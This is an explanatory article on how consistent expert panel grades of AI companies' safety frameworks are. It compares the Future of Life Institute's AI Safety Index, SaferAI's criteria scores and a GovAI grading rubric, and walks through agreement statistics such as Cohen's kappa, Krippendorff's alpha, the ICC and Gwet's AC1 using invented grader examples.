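# How reliable are expert panel ratings of AI company safety frameworks?

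## What the scorecards grade and how the grades are made

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying, assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from their most capable AI models. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A larger group of companies promised to write their own at an international summit in Seoul that same month, and by 2025 twelve companies had one.

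Outside groups grade AI companies' safety frameworks and publish scorecards, which compare several companies by grade or score. Most graders work on AI or its governance at universities and non-profit organisations. Whether another competent panel would give about the same grade to the same documents depends a good deal on what material the graders had and how much they had to decide for themselves.

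### What a safety framework contains

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have different titles but overlapping contents. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts these contents into four parts, which graders still use under slightly different names. Under risk identification, a company describes how its models could lead to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Under risk assessment, it explains which tests it runs to find dangerous capabilities and which results would be alarming. Risk mitigation covers the safeguards it will put in place at each level of capability and any red line at which it would stop. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who oversees the decision-makers, and what outsiders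 get to see.

OpenAI's framework, for example, counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars, according to evidence that staff gathered for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The framework tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviewed GPT-5's test results and concluded that the reasoning version had reached the High threshold, so the committee required safeguards before release.

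Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe an ideal framework as having two linked thresholds. If an indicator of risk passes the first, an indicator of protection has to pass the second, and the company pauses if it cannot make its protection that strong. Few frameworks are written this way. Companies write that they "may consider" a pause, or that they will act "as appropriate", and a grader has to decide how much credit to give such wording. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists features the frameworks share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests and a procedure for updating the policy. But it also notes that each company has its own approach.

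Companies also differ on how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, sets the threshold for large-scale harm at more than 50 deaths in one incident or a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI's figures, given above, are far higher, and Google DeepMind gives none. A policy with a low threshold covers more kinds of accident, while one with a high threshold stays focused on the worst cases. Graders can't tell from the documents which approach deserves more credit.

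These policies began as voluntary promises but now carry some legal weight. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must then give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, as Stelling and colleagues explain. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own, though it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces both laws and New York's RAISE Act back to the companies' frameworks.

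An official in Brussels who has to judge whether a framework meets the criteria is therefore doing something close to grading, with legal consequences. Alaga and colleagues expected this in 2024, and it was one reason they wanted outsiders to practise grading. They also hoped that public grades would start a race to the top among companies that want to look responsible. Both uses depend on the grade reflecting the framework itself. If it mostly depends on who sat on the panel, a company that rewrites its policy to earn a better grade is responding to chance differences between panels.

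### Reliability, validity and where grades can vary

Reliability is how consistently repeated or parallel grading of the same companies gives the same result. Validity is how well a grade reflects what its makers claim to measure.

Suppose a company precisely defines a threshold for dangerous hacking ability but sets it so high that a dangerous model could fall below it. Two graders check whether the framework has a clearly defined threshold, and both give it 90%. The score is reliable, but it has little validity as a sign that the company will catch the dangerous model. Stelling and colleagues raise this case about their own scores, because their criteria measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is.

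A grade can be reliable without meaning anything, but low reliability is a reason to doubt it. If one grader gives a framework a B and another gives it a D, at most one of them is right about its quality, and a reader who sees a single published grade cannot tell which.

Grades can differ for reasons unrelated to the company's conduct. Graders can interpret the same wording differently, with one reading "as appropriate" as an escape clause and another as ordinary legal prose. The panel's membership can also change. Eight people graded for the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). By the following summer, two of them had left and one new grader had joined. If a newcomer is stricter than the people who left, average grades fall even when the companies' conduct stays the same.

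Grades also depend on the rubric, which contains the written criteria and describes each grade level, and on the evidence file, the documents and summaries that graders receive. A grader who sees only the framework may think better of a company than one who also reads about its broken promises.

The two scorecards on Anthropic differ in the documents graded as well as in the graders. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic released what GovAI calls a substantially updated version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, and was at version 3.2 by the time the Future of Life Institute's graders received their evidence in June.

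### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. The fourth edition, Summer 2026, came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The institute chose them based on a public ranking of models, the companies' continued investment in new models, and a wish to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

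Safety frameworks are only one of its six domains. The institute's staff collect evidence under 37 headings, called indicators: six for risk assessment, nine for current harms, four for safety frameworks, four for existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), four for governance and accountability, and ten for information sharing. The four on safety frameworks correspond to the four parts described above. The grader gives one letter for the whole domain and doesn't grade the indicators separately.

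Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence until 3 June 2026, mainly from public documents. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. The evidence on safety frameworks is in a very long table with a column for each company or group of companies. The table contains summaries and quotations from each framework, with page references, alongside the matching provisions of the EU Code and American state laws. The institute tells graders to treat those provisions as context and to use their own judgment. SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues made their own scorecard, supplied the table's structure and some of the evidence.

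Giving the seven graders summaries is a sensible way to spare them hundreds of pages of policy, but they all rely on the same ones. If a summary omits an important clause, it misleads every grader in the same direction, and they may agree about a document that they would have judged differently had they read it in full. The shared material also makes the Index and SaferAI's scorecard less than wholly independent assessments of the same frameworks.

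On 3 June the institute sent the file to its panel of seven. The panel included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. The institute picks panel members for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They are not a random sample, which matters when estimating how a different panel would have graded.

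For each company, the domain's grading sheet has a box for a letter grade and a box for optional comments. An A requires a comprehensive framework with clear thresholds, mitigations and governance, and strong accountability. A framework earns a B if it covers the key risks with defined thresholds and oversight but has minor gaps. A C is for a basic framework that outlines risks and mitigations but "lacks clear thresholds or governance detail". A D means the framework is weak and vague, and an F means there is no credible framework. Graders may add a plus or a minus, which makes thirteen possible grades from A+ to F, five of which have descriptions.

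The scale also leaves open how to grade a framework that is good in one part and poor in another. The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so that experts can stress what they think is most important. Two graders can therefore agree on every part and still give the domain different grades. For example, both might think a company deserves a B for risk identification and risk treatment (the institute's term for mitigation) and a D for risk analysis and governance. On the usual American scale, a B is worth 3 points and a D is worth 1. If the first grader puts 70% of the weight on identification and treatment, the company gets 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4, about a C+. If the second puts 70% on analysis and governance, it gets 1.6, about a C-, which is two steps lower.

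Not every grader grades every domain. The institute assigns domains by expertise, and its account of the grading does not include the number of graders for each. In the winter edition, each domain needed grades from at least three people, but this rule does not appear in the corresponding passage of the summer edition. The institute published 54 letter grades, one for each of nine companies in each of six domains. If all seven graders had graded every company in every domain, they would have produced 378 individual grades. The actual number is smaller, and the institute has not published it.

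The staff then convert the letter grades to numbers and take the mean of each company's grades in each domain. The mean of the six domain scores is the overall grade. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

The grades for safety frameworks appear below alongside those from the previous two editions, starting with the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

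| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D+ | D |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | F | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F |
| *Graders on the panel* | *6* | *8* | *7* |

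Some of these changes follow new documents, as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued new versions in spring 2026. But other grades changed without a new document. xAI's framework dates from 20 August 2025, before the winter panel met, and its grade fell from D+ to D the next summer. OpenAI last updated its framework on 15 April 2025, while the institute was still collecting evidence for the first of the three editions, and its grade has since risen from C to C+. Alibaba Cloud had no framework in either edition that included it, and its grade rose from F to D-.

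These changes are each a single step on the letter scale and aren't necessarily errors. The evidence file changed between editions, and some graders in 2026 gave Alibaba Cloud credit for having a dedicated safety team. The changes still give a first idea of how far a grade can move while the framework itself stays the same.

For the four companies without a framework, the staff filled the columns with the text of general safety commitments the companies had signed, and noted that it was there for reference only. One grader dismissed the commitments as "generic", but the companies still received some credit for them, so what the staff put in an empty column can evidently affect a grade.

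### SaferAI's 780 scores

SaferAI's researchers, by contrast, score each framework on 65 criteria and calculate a total, rather than judging the framework as a whole. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had kept the promise made in Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. They gave 780 scores in all.

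The researchers took the criteria from an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues (2025), who had adapted risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion comes with a checklist. Under one criterion, a company must state the maximum risk it will accept in each area, and a description in words is enough. The criteria fall under the usual four dimensions, which count equally towards the total. Within each dimension, the researchers weight the criteria by how important they think each one is. For some criteria, where a company can reach the same goal in different ways, they take the better of two scores. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider".

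A score can take seven values:

| Score | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the criterion |
| 10% | Bare acknowledgement, almost no detail |
| 25% | Partly addressed, with limited information |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with decent information and important gaps |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Excellent and comprehensive |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

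The steps are narrower at the two ends because the researchers think telling absence from a bare mention takes more precision than separating the middle levels. In the middle, the difference between "limited" and "decent" information is worth 25 points, though Stelling and colleagues admit that this boundary is not always clear and that reasonable people might place a passage on either side of it.

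A criterion of average weight makes up one sixty-fifth of the total, so such a disagreement, moving its grade from 25% to 50%, changes a company's overall score by about 0.4 percentage points. Three such changes in the same direction would cover the one-point gap between Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%). Closing the gap between Anthropic and Cohere (8%) would take many more.

The researchers read only the frameworks. For SaferAI's first scorecard, in 2024, they had also used other public documents, including research papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. They stopped because large companies publish much more than small ones, and because it is hard to know whether a practice described in an old research paper is still in use. The change probably made the scores more reliable, since they depend less on which papers a grader happens to know. But it also made them less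 valid, because scores based only on the frameworks don't reflect whether companies keep their commitments. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released its model Grok 4 without the accompanying evaluation report, despite a commitment in its framework to share such results.

One researcher gave the first scores for three of the four dimensions, and a second scored risk governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency between companies and sound reasoning. Where a company updated its framework in the meantime, the team rescored the affected criteria and checked the other companies' scores against the new ones. They repeated the process "until disagreements were minimal". SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third of the twelve with 24%. The researchers disclose this, but an outside panel would not have had this conflict of interest.

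### AI Lab Watch and the rubric of 2024

AI Lab Watch is a smaller project, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who last updated it in September 2025. It gives companies percentage scores for what they do to avert catastrophic risks in general, of which frameworks are only a part. Stelling and colleagues report its scores as 20% for Google DeepMind and 5% for Meta, while their own scores for the two companies are nearly equal. The Future of Life Institute uses the site's tracking of safety research as evidence in the domain of existential safety. Because AI Lab Watch is one person's project, there is little agreement between graders to measure, so testing its reliability would mean checking whether he would give the same scores again a few months later and whether anyone else would give them too.

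The remaining piece, by Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a rubric without any grades. They wrote it when only four companies had a framework, and offered it for others to use. It has seven criteria in three groups. Two are about effectiveness: how likely the framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it (credibility), and whether it allows for uncertainty (robustness). Three are about whether the company will follow it: how hard the commitments are to meet (feasibility), how likely staff are to comply (compliance), and whether staff have the resources and independence to do so (empowerment). Two are about whether outsiders can understand the commitments (transparency) and examine them (external scrutiny). The criteria are divided into 21 indicators, such as whether the framework contains safety margins and whether it is clear who is responsible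 for carrying it out.

Graders give each criterion a letter from A to F, including E. The description of each letter covers how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the company's effort is in proportion to the stakes. These considerations can support different grades. For example, a small company may satisfy the core of a criterion, which fits a C, with an effort that a grader finds plainly out of proportion to the danger, which fits a D or lower.

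Alaga and colleagues propose three ways of using the rubric:

- In a survey, independent experts grade each criterion separately, preferably more than twenty of them, and someone averages the results.
- In a Delphi study, the experts first grade in private, then receive the group's grades with anonymous summaries of the reasons, discuss them in a workshop, and may change their grades afterwards.
- In an audit, a third party grades with access to confidential documents and to staff.

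The survey is the cheapest method, and the Index is similar in form, though it uses seven people and a different rubric. An audit would give graders much better evidence on some criteria, such as whether a company's safety staff have enough resources, which outsiders can say little about. But an audit requires the company's cooperation, so no outside group can decide on its own to audit nine companies at once.

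Alaga and colleagues write that different graders can reach different scores because robustness and feasibility are abstract. They expect the most trouble with the middle grades, where quality differs less than at the extremes. The five companies that have a framework all received grades in this middle range, from D to B-, in the Summer 2026 Index. Alaga and colleagues also advise against a single overall grade, because the criteria are unlikely to be equally important and strengths elsewhere should not make up for a failure on credibility. Both the Index and SaferAI's scorecard nevertheless include an overall result.

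### What the makers disclose about agreement

The Future of Life Institute discloses very little about the reliability of its grades. The grading and limitations sections of its Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions contain no reliability figure. The institute acknowledges that graders' backgrounds shape their judgments, and that letting graders choose their own weights is in tension with keeping the grades consistent. It does not estimate how large the resulting differences are, and readers cannot work that out from a published average, because three Cs average 2.0 and so do an A, a C and an F.

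The comments show a little of what individual graders thought. On governance and accountability, the institute reports that graders "diverged" over the companies with the least evidence. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies received an F, so the published grades don't show this disagreement. On safety frameworks, the report attributes some comments to "one reviewer" and others to "multiple reviewers". Comments are optional, so we can't tell whether the other reviewers agreed.

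The institute could publish a measure of agreement for each domain without exposing any individual grader. Keeping individual grades confidential is reasonable, because academics may speak more freely about powerful companies when nobody can trace a failing grade to them. The institute already has the grades, some statistics can handle small panels and missing grades, and the calculation would take an afternoon. Alaga and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a survey report could include the variance for each criterion beside the average. Their paper doesn't measure agreement, because its only grades are invented ones for five imaginary frameworks.

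Stelling and colleagues are much more open about their reasons, but they give hardly any more information about agreement. They report that disagreements were minimal at the end but not how large they were at the start, and they give no figure for either. Two people who review scores they can already see are also not scoring independently. A reviewer who would have chosen 25% on their own may well accept a 50% if the reasoning beside it looks sound.

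SaferAI's researchers have published all 780 scores, each with the passages from the framework and the argument behind it, more than 100,000 words in total. Another group could test the scores' reliability by grading a sample of the criteria on the same versions of the same frameworks and counting how often the two sets match. The new graders would have to do this without first seeing the published scores.

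## Measuring whether graders agree

The easiest test of agreement is to count how often two sets of grades match, but the count alone can mislead. Two graders who give almost every company a D will match most of the time, regardless of what they read. If they instead always differ by one small step, they will never match, even though they see the companies in nearly the same way. Statisticians have proposed many coefficients to deal with these problems, though a scorecard needs only a few. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) mentions a survey of 43 for unordered categories alone.

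These coefficients mean little unless the graders worked separately from the same instructions. SaferAI's second review would not qualify, because the scores were already visible. Hayes and Krippendorff also ask for the kind of graders who could be found elsewhere, since the goal is to learn how other people would have graded.

### Raw agreement

Suppose three graders score five invented companies from 0 (worst) to 3 (best):

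| Company | First grader | Second grader | Third grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Birch | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Cedar | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Damson | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Elm | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two graders gave the same score. The first and second graders match on Alder, Cedar and Elm, which is 60%. The third grader matches each of the others only once, or 20%. The average over the three pairs is 33%, although the graders never differ by more than a point and most readers would say they broadly agree.

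With more than two graders, a stricter measure is how often all of them gave the same score. Here they never did, so the figure is 0%. People call both figures raw agreement, so anyone reporting one has to specify which it is.

### Cohen's kappa and its weighted form

Cohen's kappa compares the raw agreement of two graders with the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E)

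A is the raw agreement, and E is the agreement expected if each grader kept their own mix of scores but assigned them to companies at random. The first grader gave the five companies two 3s, one 2, one 1 and one 0. The second gave one 3, two 2s and two 0s. The chance that both give a 3 is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The chance is also 0.08 for a 2 and for a 0, but it is zero for a 1 because the second grader never gave one. E is therefore 0.24, and kappa is (0.60 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.47. Kappa for the first and third graders is 0, because their raw agreement of 20% equals the agreement expected by chance.

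A kappa of 0 seems harsh for two people who are never more than a point apart. The reason is that Cohen's formula gives no credit for a near miss. Weighted kappa does, by measuring how far apart the scores are:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed distance) / (average distance expected by chance)

If distance is the number of points between two scores, the first and second graders are 0.4 apart on average, against 1.36 expected by chance, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.71. Many analysts square the distance so that large gaps count for more, which raises the kappa for the same two graders to 1 − 0.4/2.96 = 0.86. Their kappa is therefore 0.47, 0.71 or 0.86 depending on the weights, so a weighted kappa is of little use unless its weights are stated.

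Weights can also show where graders disagree. In *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, Landis and Koch (1977) analysed how two neurologists sorted patients into certain, probable, possible and doubtful cases of multiple sclerosis. They calculated kappa several times, each time treating more neighbouring categories as equivalent. Someone could do the same with letter grades, first ignoring pluses and minuses and then merging B with C, to see at which step the graders agree.

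Hayes and Krippendorff object to kappa for another reason. E depends on each grader's own mix of scores, so for the same raw agreement, two graders with different habits have a lower E, and therefore a higher kappa, than two who use the scale alike. If the aim is to find out whether graders are interchangeable, different habits should lower the coefficient. An older coefficient, Scott's pi, pools the two mixes before calculating E. For the first and second graders, it gives 0.44 instead of 0.47. The gap is small here, but it grows when one grader is much stricter than the other.

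### More than two graders

Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi to any number of graders. The formula is the same as Cohen's, but A is the average agreement over all pairs of graders, and E comes from the pooled scores. The fifteen scores in the example consist of three 3s, five 2s, four 1s and three 0s, so E is (3² + 5² + 4² + 3²) / 15² = 0.26. With A at 0.33, Fleiss' kappa is 0.10. Different people can grade different companies, but each company needs the same number of grades. The coefficient ignores the order of the scores, so it suits yes-or-no items better than letter grades.

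Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when their scores bear no relation to the companies. It can fall below 0 if graders disagree more than they would by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) shows how to calculate it for several kinds of data. The calculations differ only in how they measure the distance between two scores.

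If we first treat the scores as evenly spaced numbers, the distance between two scores is their squared difference. Five companies with three pairs of graders each make fifteen pairs. The scores differ by one point in ten of these pairs and are equal in five, so the observed disagreement is 10/15 = 0.67. To find the chance disagreement, we compare each of the fifteen scores with every other, regardless of company. The squared differences for these 105 pairs add up to 236, an average of 2.25. Alpha is 1 − 0.67/2.25, or about 0.70.

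Now treat the scores as unordered labels, like colours, so that any mismatch counts as 1. The observed disagreement is still 0.67, because every mismatch was a single point anyway. But a 3 against a 0 now counts no more than a 3 against a 2, and the chance disagreement drops to 83/105 = 0.79. Alpha is about 0.16. (Fleiss' kappa gave 0.10 for the same unordered data because its chance term assumes an unlimited number of scores, while alpha's uses the actual fifteen.)

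An ordinal version is also available for scores that have an order but not necessarily equal steps. The distance between two scores then depends on how many of the graders' scores lie between them. In the example, this version gives 0.73.

In real data, alpha can differ widely depending on whether rating levels are treated as labels or as ordered. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) reports a study in which four pathologists assessed 50 breast cancer samples. On one measure with ten levels, the observed agreement was only 10%. Alpha was 0.20 with the levels treated as labels and 0.81 with them treated as ordered.

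Researchers should choose the version of alpha that fits how the scores are used, and they should choose it before seeing any results. The Future of Life Institute converts letter grades to numbers and averages them, which assumes the grades are evenly spaced, so the evenly spaced version fits its Index. SaferAI's researchers add up percentages, so a version that uses squared differences between the percentages would fit, though the ordinal version is a sensible check on whether the uneven steps of their scale matter. The R package *krippendorffsalpha* handles all of these versions and lets users define their own distance.

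### Missing grades

Alpha can also be used when some graders skip some companies. The calculation includes every company with at least two grades and leaves out any company with only one, because there is nothing to compare that grade with. In Krippendorff's example, four people assess twelve items and leave out seven of the 48 possible values. Of the 41 that remain, one is the only value for its item, so the calculation uses 40.

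Zapf and colleagues tested how missing ratings affect Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa by randomly deleting up to half of the values in simulated data. Alpha barely changed. Kappa was off by more than 20% when half the values were missing, because they had to exclude every item with a missing value to calculate it. Alpha is therefore the natural choice for the Index, where not every grader covers every domain.

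But graders rarely skip companies at random. Suppose the third grader had been unsure about Elm and left it blank. Their 1 was the only score for Elm that differed from the others, and without it alpha rises from 0.70 to 0.76. The panel would look more reliable because a grader had left out a score they were unsure about. A report should therefore state how many grades each coefficient is based on and, where possible, why any are missing.

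### How a wide field flatters a panel

If we remove Damson and Elm from the table and keep the top three companies, alpha falls from 0.70 to 0.25, even though the graders disagree as much as before. Six of the nine remaining pairs of ratings for the same company differ by one point, so the observed disagreement is still 0.67. But the ratings are now three 3s, five 2s and a single 1, so the average squared difference between any two of them is only 32/36 = 0.89.

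The graders have not changed. The first figure was high mainly because the two weakest companies are so far behind the rest that they are easy to tell apart from the leaders. A reader can learn very little from a score of 2 among the three leaders, since each of them received at least one.

A panel can reach an alpha of 0.70 even when its graders disagree about which company is best. Alpha does not depend on which grader gave which score, so it stays the same if Alder's scores are 2, 3, 3 instead of 3, 3, 2. But the first grader then ranks Birch above Alder, while the other two rank Alder above Birch.

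This matters for any scorecard that mixes companies with and without a safety framework, as the Index does. The four companies without one got the lowest grades in the Summer 2026 edition. An alpha for all nine companies would partly reflect easy agreement that those four have no framework. It could be high even if the panel had no stable view on whether Anthropic's framework is better than OpenAI's, which is probably what most readers want to know.

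The makers of a scorecard can guard against this by calculating alpha twice, once for the whole field and once for the companies that have a framework. They should also report the disagreement in grade points. In the example, the average gap between two graders is two-thirds of a point, whether it is calculated for five companies or three.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is for numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between companies, as opposed to differences between graders and leftover noise. The usual way to estimate it is an analysis of variance, which splits the variation into three mean squares: C for companies, G for graders, and R for the remainder. With n companies and k graders who each score every company, the ICC for a single grader is

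ICC (one grader) = (C − R) / (C + (k − 1)R + k(G − R)/n)

and the ICC for the average of all k graders is

ICC (average) = (C − R) / (C + (G − R)/n)

In the example, C is 3.1, G is 0.27 and R is 0.35. The ICC is 0.73 for one grader and 0.89 for the average of three. The single-grader ICC is close to the alpha of 0.70. This is expected, since Hayes and Krippendorff explain that the two coefficients are equal for two graders and evenly spaced scores (very nearly equal in small samples).

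The average is more reliable than a single grader's rating because the graders' individual quirks partly cancel out. The right figure to quote depends on whether people will read averages or individual ratings. The Index publishes averages, so the second formula applies to its grades, while the first measures how far to trust one grader's opinion. Software often prints both figures, so it is easy to mistake 0.89 for a measure of how well the individual graders agree.

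These formulas count it as disagreement if one grader is consistently stricter than another. A second form of the ICC, for consistency, leaves out the term with G and measures only whether graders see the same differences between companies. Among the top three companies, the third grader always gives exactly one point less than the first, and the ICC for a single grader is 0.40 if strictness counts and 0.67 if it does not. A strict grader who grades every company does not change the ranking, but the same framework gets a lower letter grade when that grader is on the panel. The form that counts strictness is therefore the right one for scorecards that publish letters.

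Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, gives a guide for matching coefficients to the design of AI evaluations, and most of it carries over to company scorecards:

| Design | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two graders, unordered categories or yes/no items | Cohen's kappa |
| Two graders, ordered grades | Weighted kappa or ordinal alpha |
| Three or more graders, yes/no items, no gaps | Fleiss' kappa |
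| Three or more graders, ordered grades | Ordinal alpha, or the evenly spaced version if the grades are averaged |
| Numerical scores, every grader scores every company | ICC |
| Some grades missing | Krippendorff's alpha |

### When most items are absent

Checklists bring a different problem. Most companies' frameworks lack most of what a demanding rubric asks for, so graders spend much of their time recording absences. Suppose two graders go through 100 items and mark whether a framework contains each one:

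| | Second grader: present | Second grader: absent |
|---|---|---|
| **First grader: present** | 2 | 4 |
| **First grader: absent** | 4 | 90 |

The two graders agree on 92 of the 100 items, so raw agreement is 92%. Each marked 6% of the items as present. If they had marked items at random at that rate, they would both have marked an item absent 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of the time and present 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of the time, for an expected agreement of 88.72%. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29.

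*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives a more extreme example. Two graders classify 125 people and agree on 118 of them, or 94%, yet Scott's pi is slightly below zero.

Many statisticians call this a paradox, and some regard it as a defect in kappa, but in the checklist example the low figure is a useful warning. Between them, the two graders marked ten items as present, but both marked only two of those. Anyone relying on them to learn what a company has promised would get two rather different lists.

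### Gwet's AC1 and the case against it

Gwet responded with a new coefficient, AC1. Its formula has the same form as kappa's, (A − E) / (1 − E), but it defines chance agreement, E, differently. Gwet assumes that each grader knows the right answer for some items and tosses a coin for the rest. Two graders can agree by chance only when at least one of them tosses a coin, in which case they agree half the time.

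Nobody can observe how often graders are guessing, so Gwet estimates it from their answers. Pure coin-tossing would mark about half the items as present. If graders mark very few or very many, they are probably not guessing much. Where p is the average share of items marked present, Gwet puts the probability of guessing at 4p(1 − p), which gives

E = 2p(1 − p)

For the checklist, p is 0.06 and E is 0.11. AC1 is therefore (0.92 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11) = 0.91, which is close to the raw agreement of 0.92 and far above the kappa of 0.29.

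Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend using AC1 in all cases. They asked three graders to classify 57 clinical trials on points including whether each trial assigned individuals or whole communities to treatments. On that point, all three graders agreed on 84% of the trials, yet kappa was 0.04. AC1 was 0.88, which the researchers found much more plausible. But one grader never used the "community" category, and the other two used it four and six times. The high AC1 therefore shows that nearly all the trials assigned individuals, but not that these graders could recognise the exceptions.

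Vach and Gerke (2023) make this objection in general form in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They point out that 2p(1 − p) is the probability that two independent graders would disagree, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. As a category becomes rarer, chance agreement becomes more likely, so kappa falls for any given level of raw agreement, whereas AC1 rises.

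AC1 can be high even when graders agree no more often than chance would predict. If the two graders had each marked six checklist items as present at random, their expected raw agreement would be 88.7%, with an AC1 of 0.87 and a kappa of 0. If they had never marked the same item as present, raw agreement would be 88%, AC1 would still be 0.86, and kappa would be slightly negative. Vach and Gerke also reject Gwet's argument that AC1 is less biased, because the "true" value in that comparison comes from the same coin-tossing model as AC1.

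The dispute is about whether agreeing that something is absent shows skill. Sometimes it does, because a grader may have to read forty pages closely to be sure that a framework never commits the company to a pause. Gwet is right that a rare category doesn't mean graders are guessing. But when a company has no framework, or hardly any company satisfies the item, agreeing takes no skill, and AC1 still counts that agreement in full. For scorecards, I would not report AC1 alone. I would include the four numbers in the table, which take up little space and show how many of the claimed commitments both graders found.

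### Cut-offs

The best-known labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch:

| Label | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | More than 0.80 |
| Substantial | More than 0.60, up to 0.80 |
| Moderate | More than 0.40, up to 0.60 |
| Fair | More than 0.20, up to 0.40 |
| Slight | From 0 up to 0.20 |
| Poor | Negative |

Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing how well the two neurologists agreed. The two gave the same diagnosis to 43% of the patients in Winnipeg and 48% of those in New Orleans, for kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair". Researchers in many fields have since used the labels as if they were a standard.

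The labels mean little unless the reader knows which version of kappa was used. In the invented example, the first and second graders' agreement is "moderate" with plain kappa, "substantial" with linear weights and "almost perfect" with squared weights. Vach and Gerke add that nobody should apply the labels to AC1, which is usually higher than kappa on the same data.

Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter. According to the summary in ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of a manual for text-analysis software, researchers should reject data with an alpha below 0.667 and can in most cases rely on data at 0.80 or above. Content analysts customarily draw only tentative conclusions from data between the two. An alpha of 0.80 means that graders disagree a fifth as much as they would by chance, and 0.667 means a third as much. There is no mathematical reason for choosing these particular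 cut-offs.

How much agreement is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be, and the same manual advises a higher threshold when a result could endanger someone's life. Caban applies this thinking to AI evaluation, proposing a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scores on safety and risk, and 0.80 where a score decides deployment or legal compliance. These thresholds are also proposals, but they depend on how the scores will be used. A newspaper comparing companies might accept 0.70, while a regulator deciding whether a framework meets the law should want more.

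A cut-off also doesn't account for which companies are being graded. The same three graders pass Krippendorff's lower cut-off with five companies and fail it badly with three. Hayes and Krippendorff stress that agreement "significantly better than chance" is no substitute for a cut-off, since a panel can pass that test and still disagree too much for anyone to rely on its grades.

### Intervals, and why few companies leave them wide

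A coefficient calculated from a handful of companies might have been different with another handful, and bootstrapping estimates how different. The analyst draws companies at random from the actual list, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new list is as long as the original. Some companies appear more than once and others not at all, and all of a company's grades are included each time it appears. The analyst calculates alpha for the new list, repeats the process a thousand times or more, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

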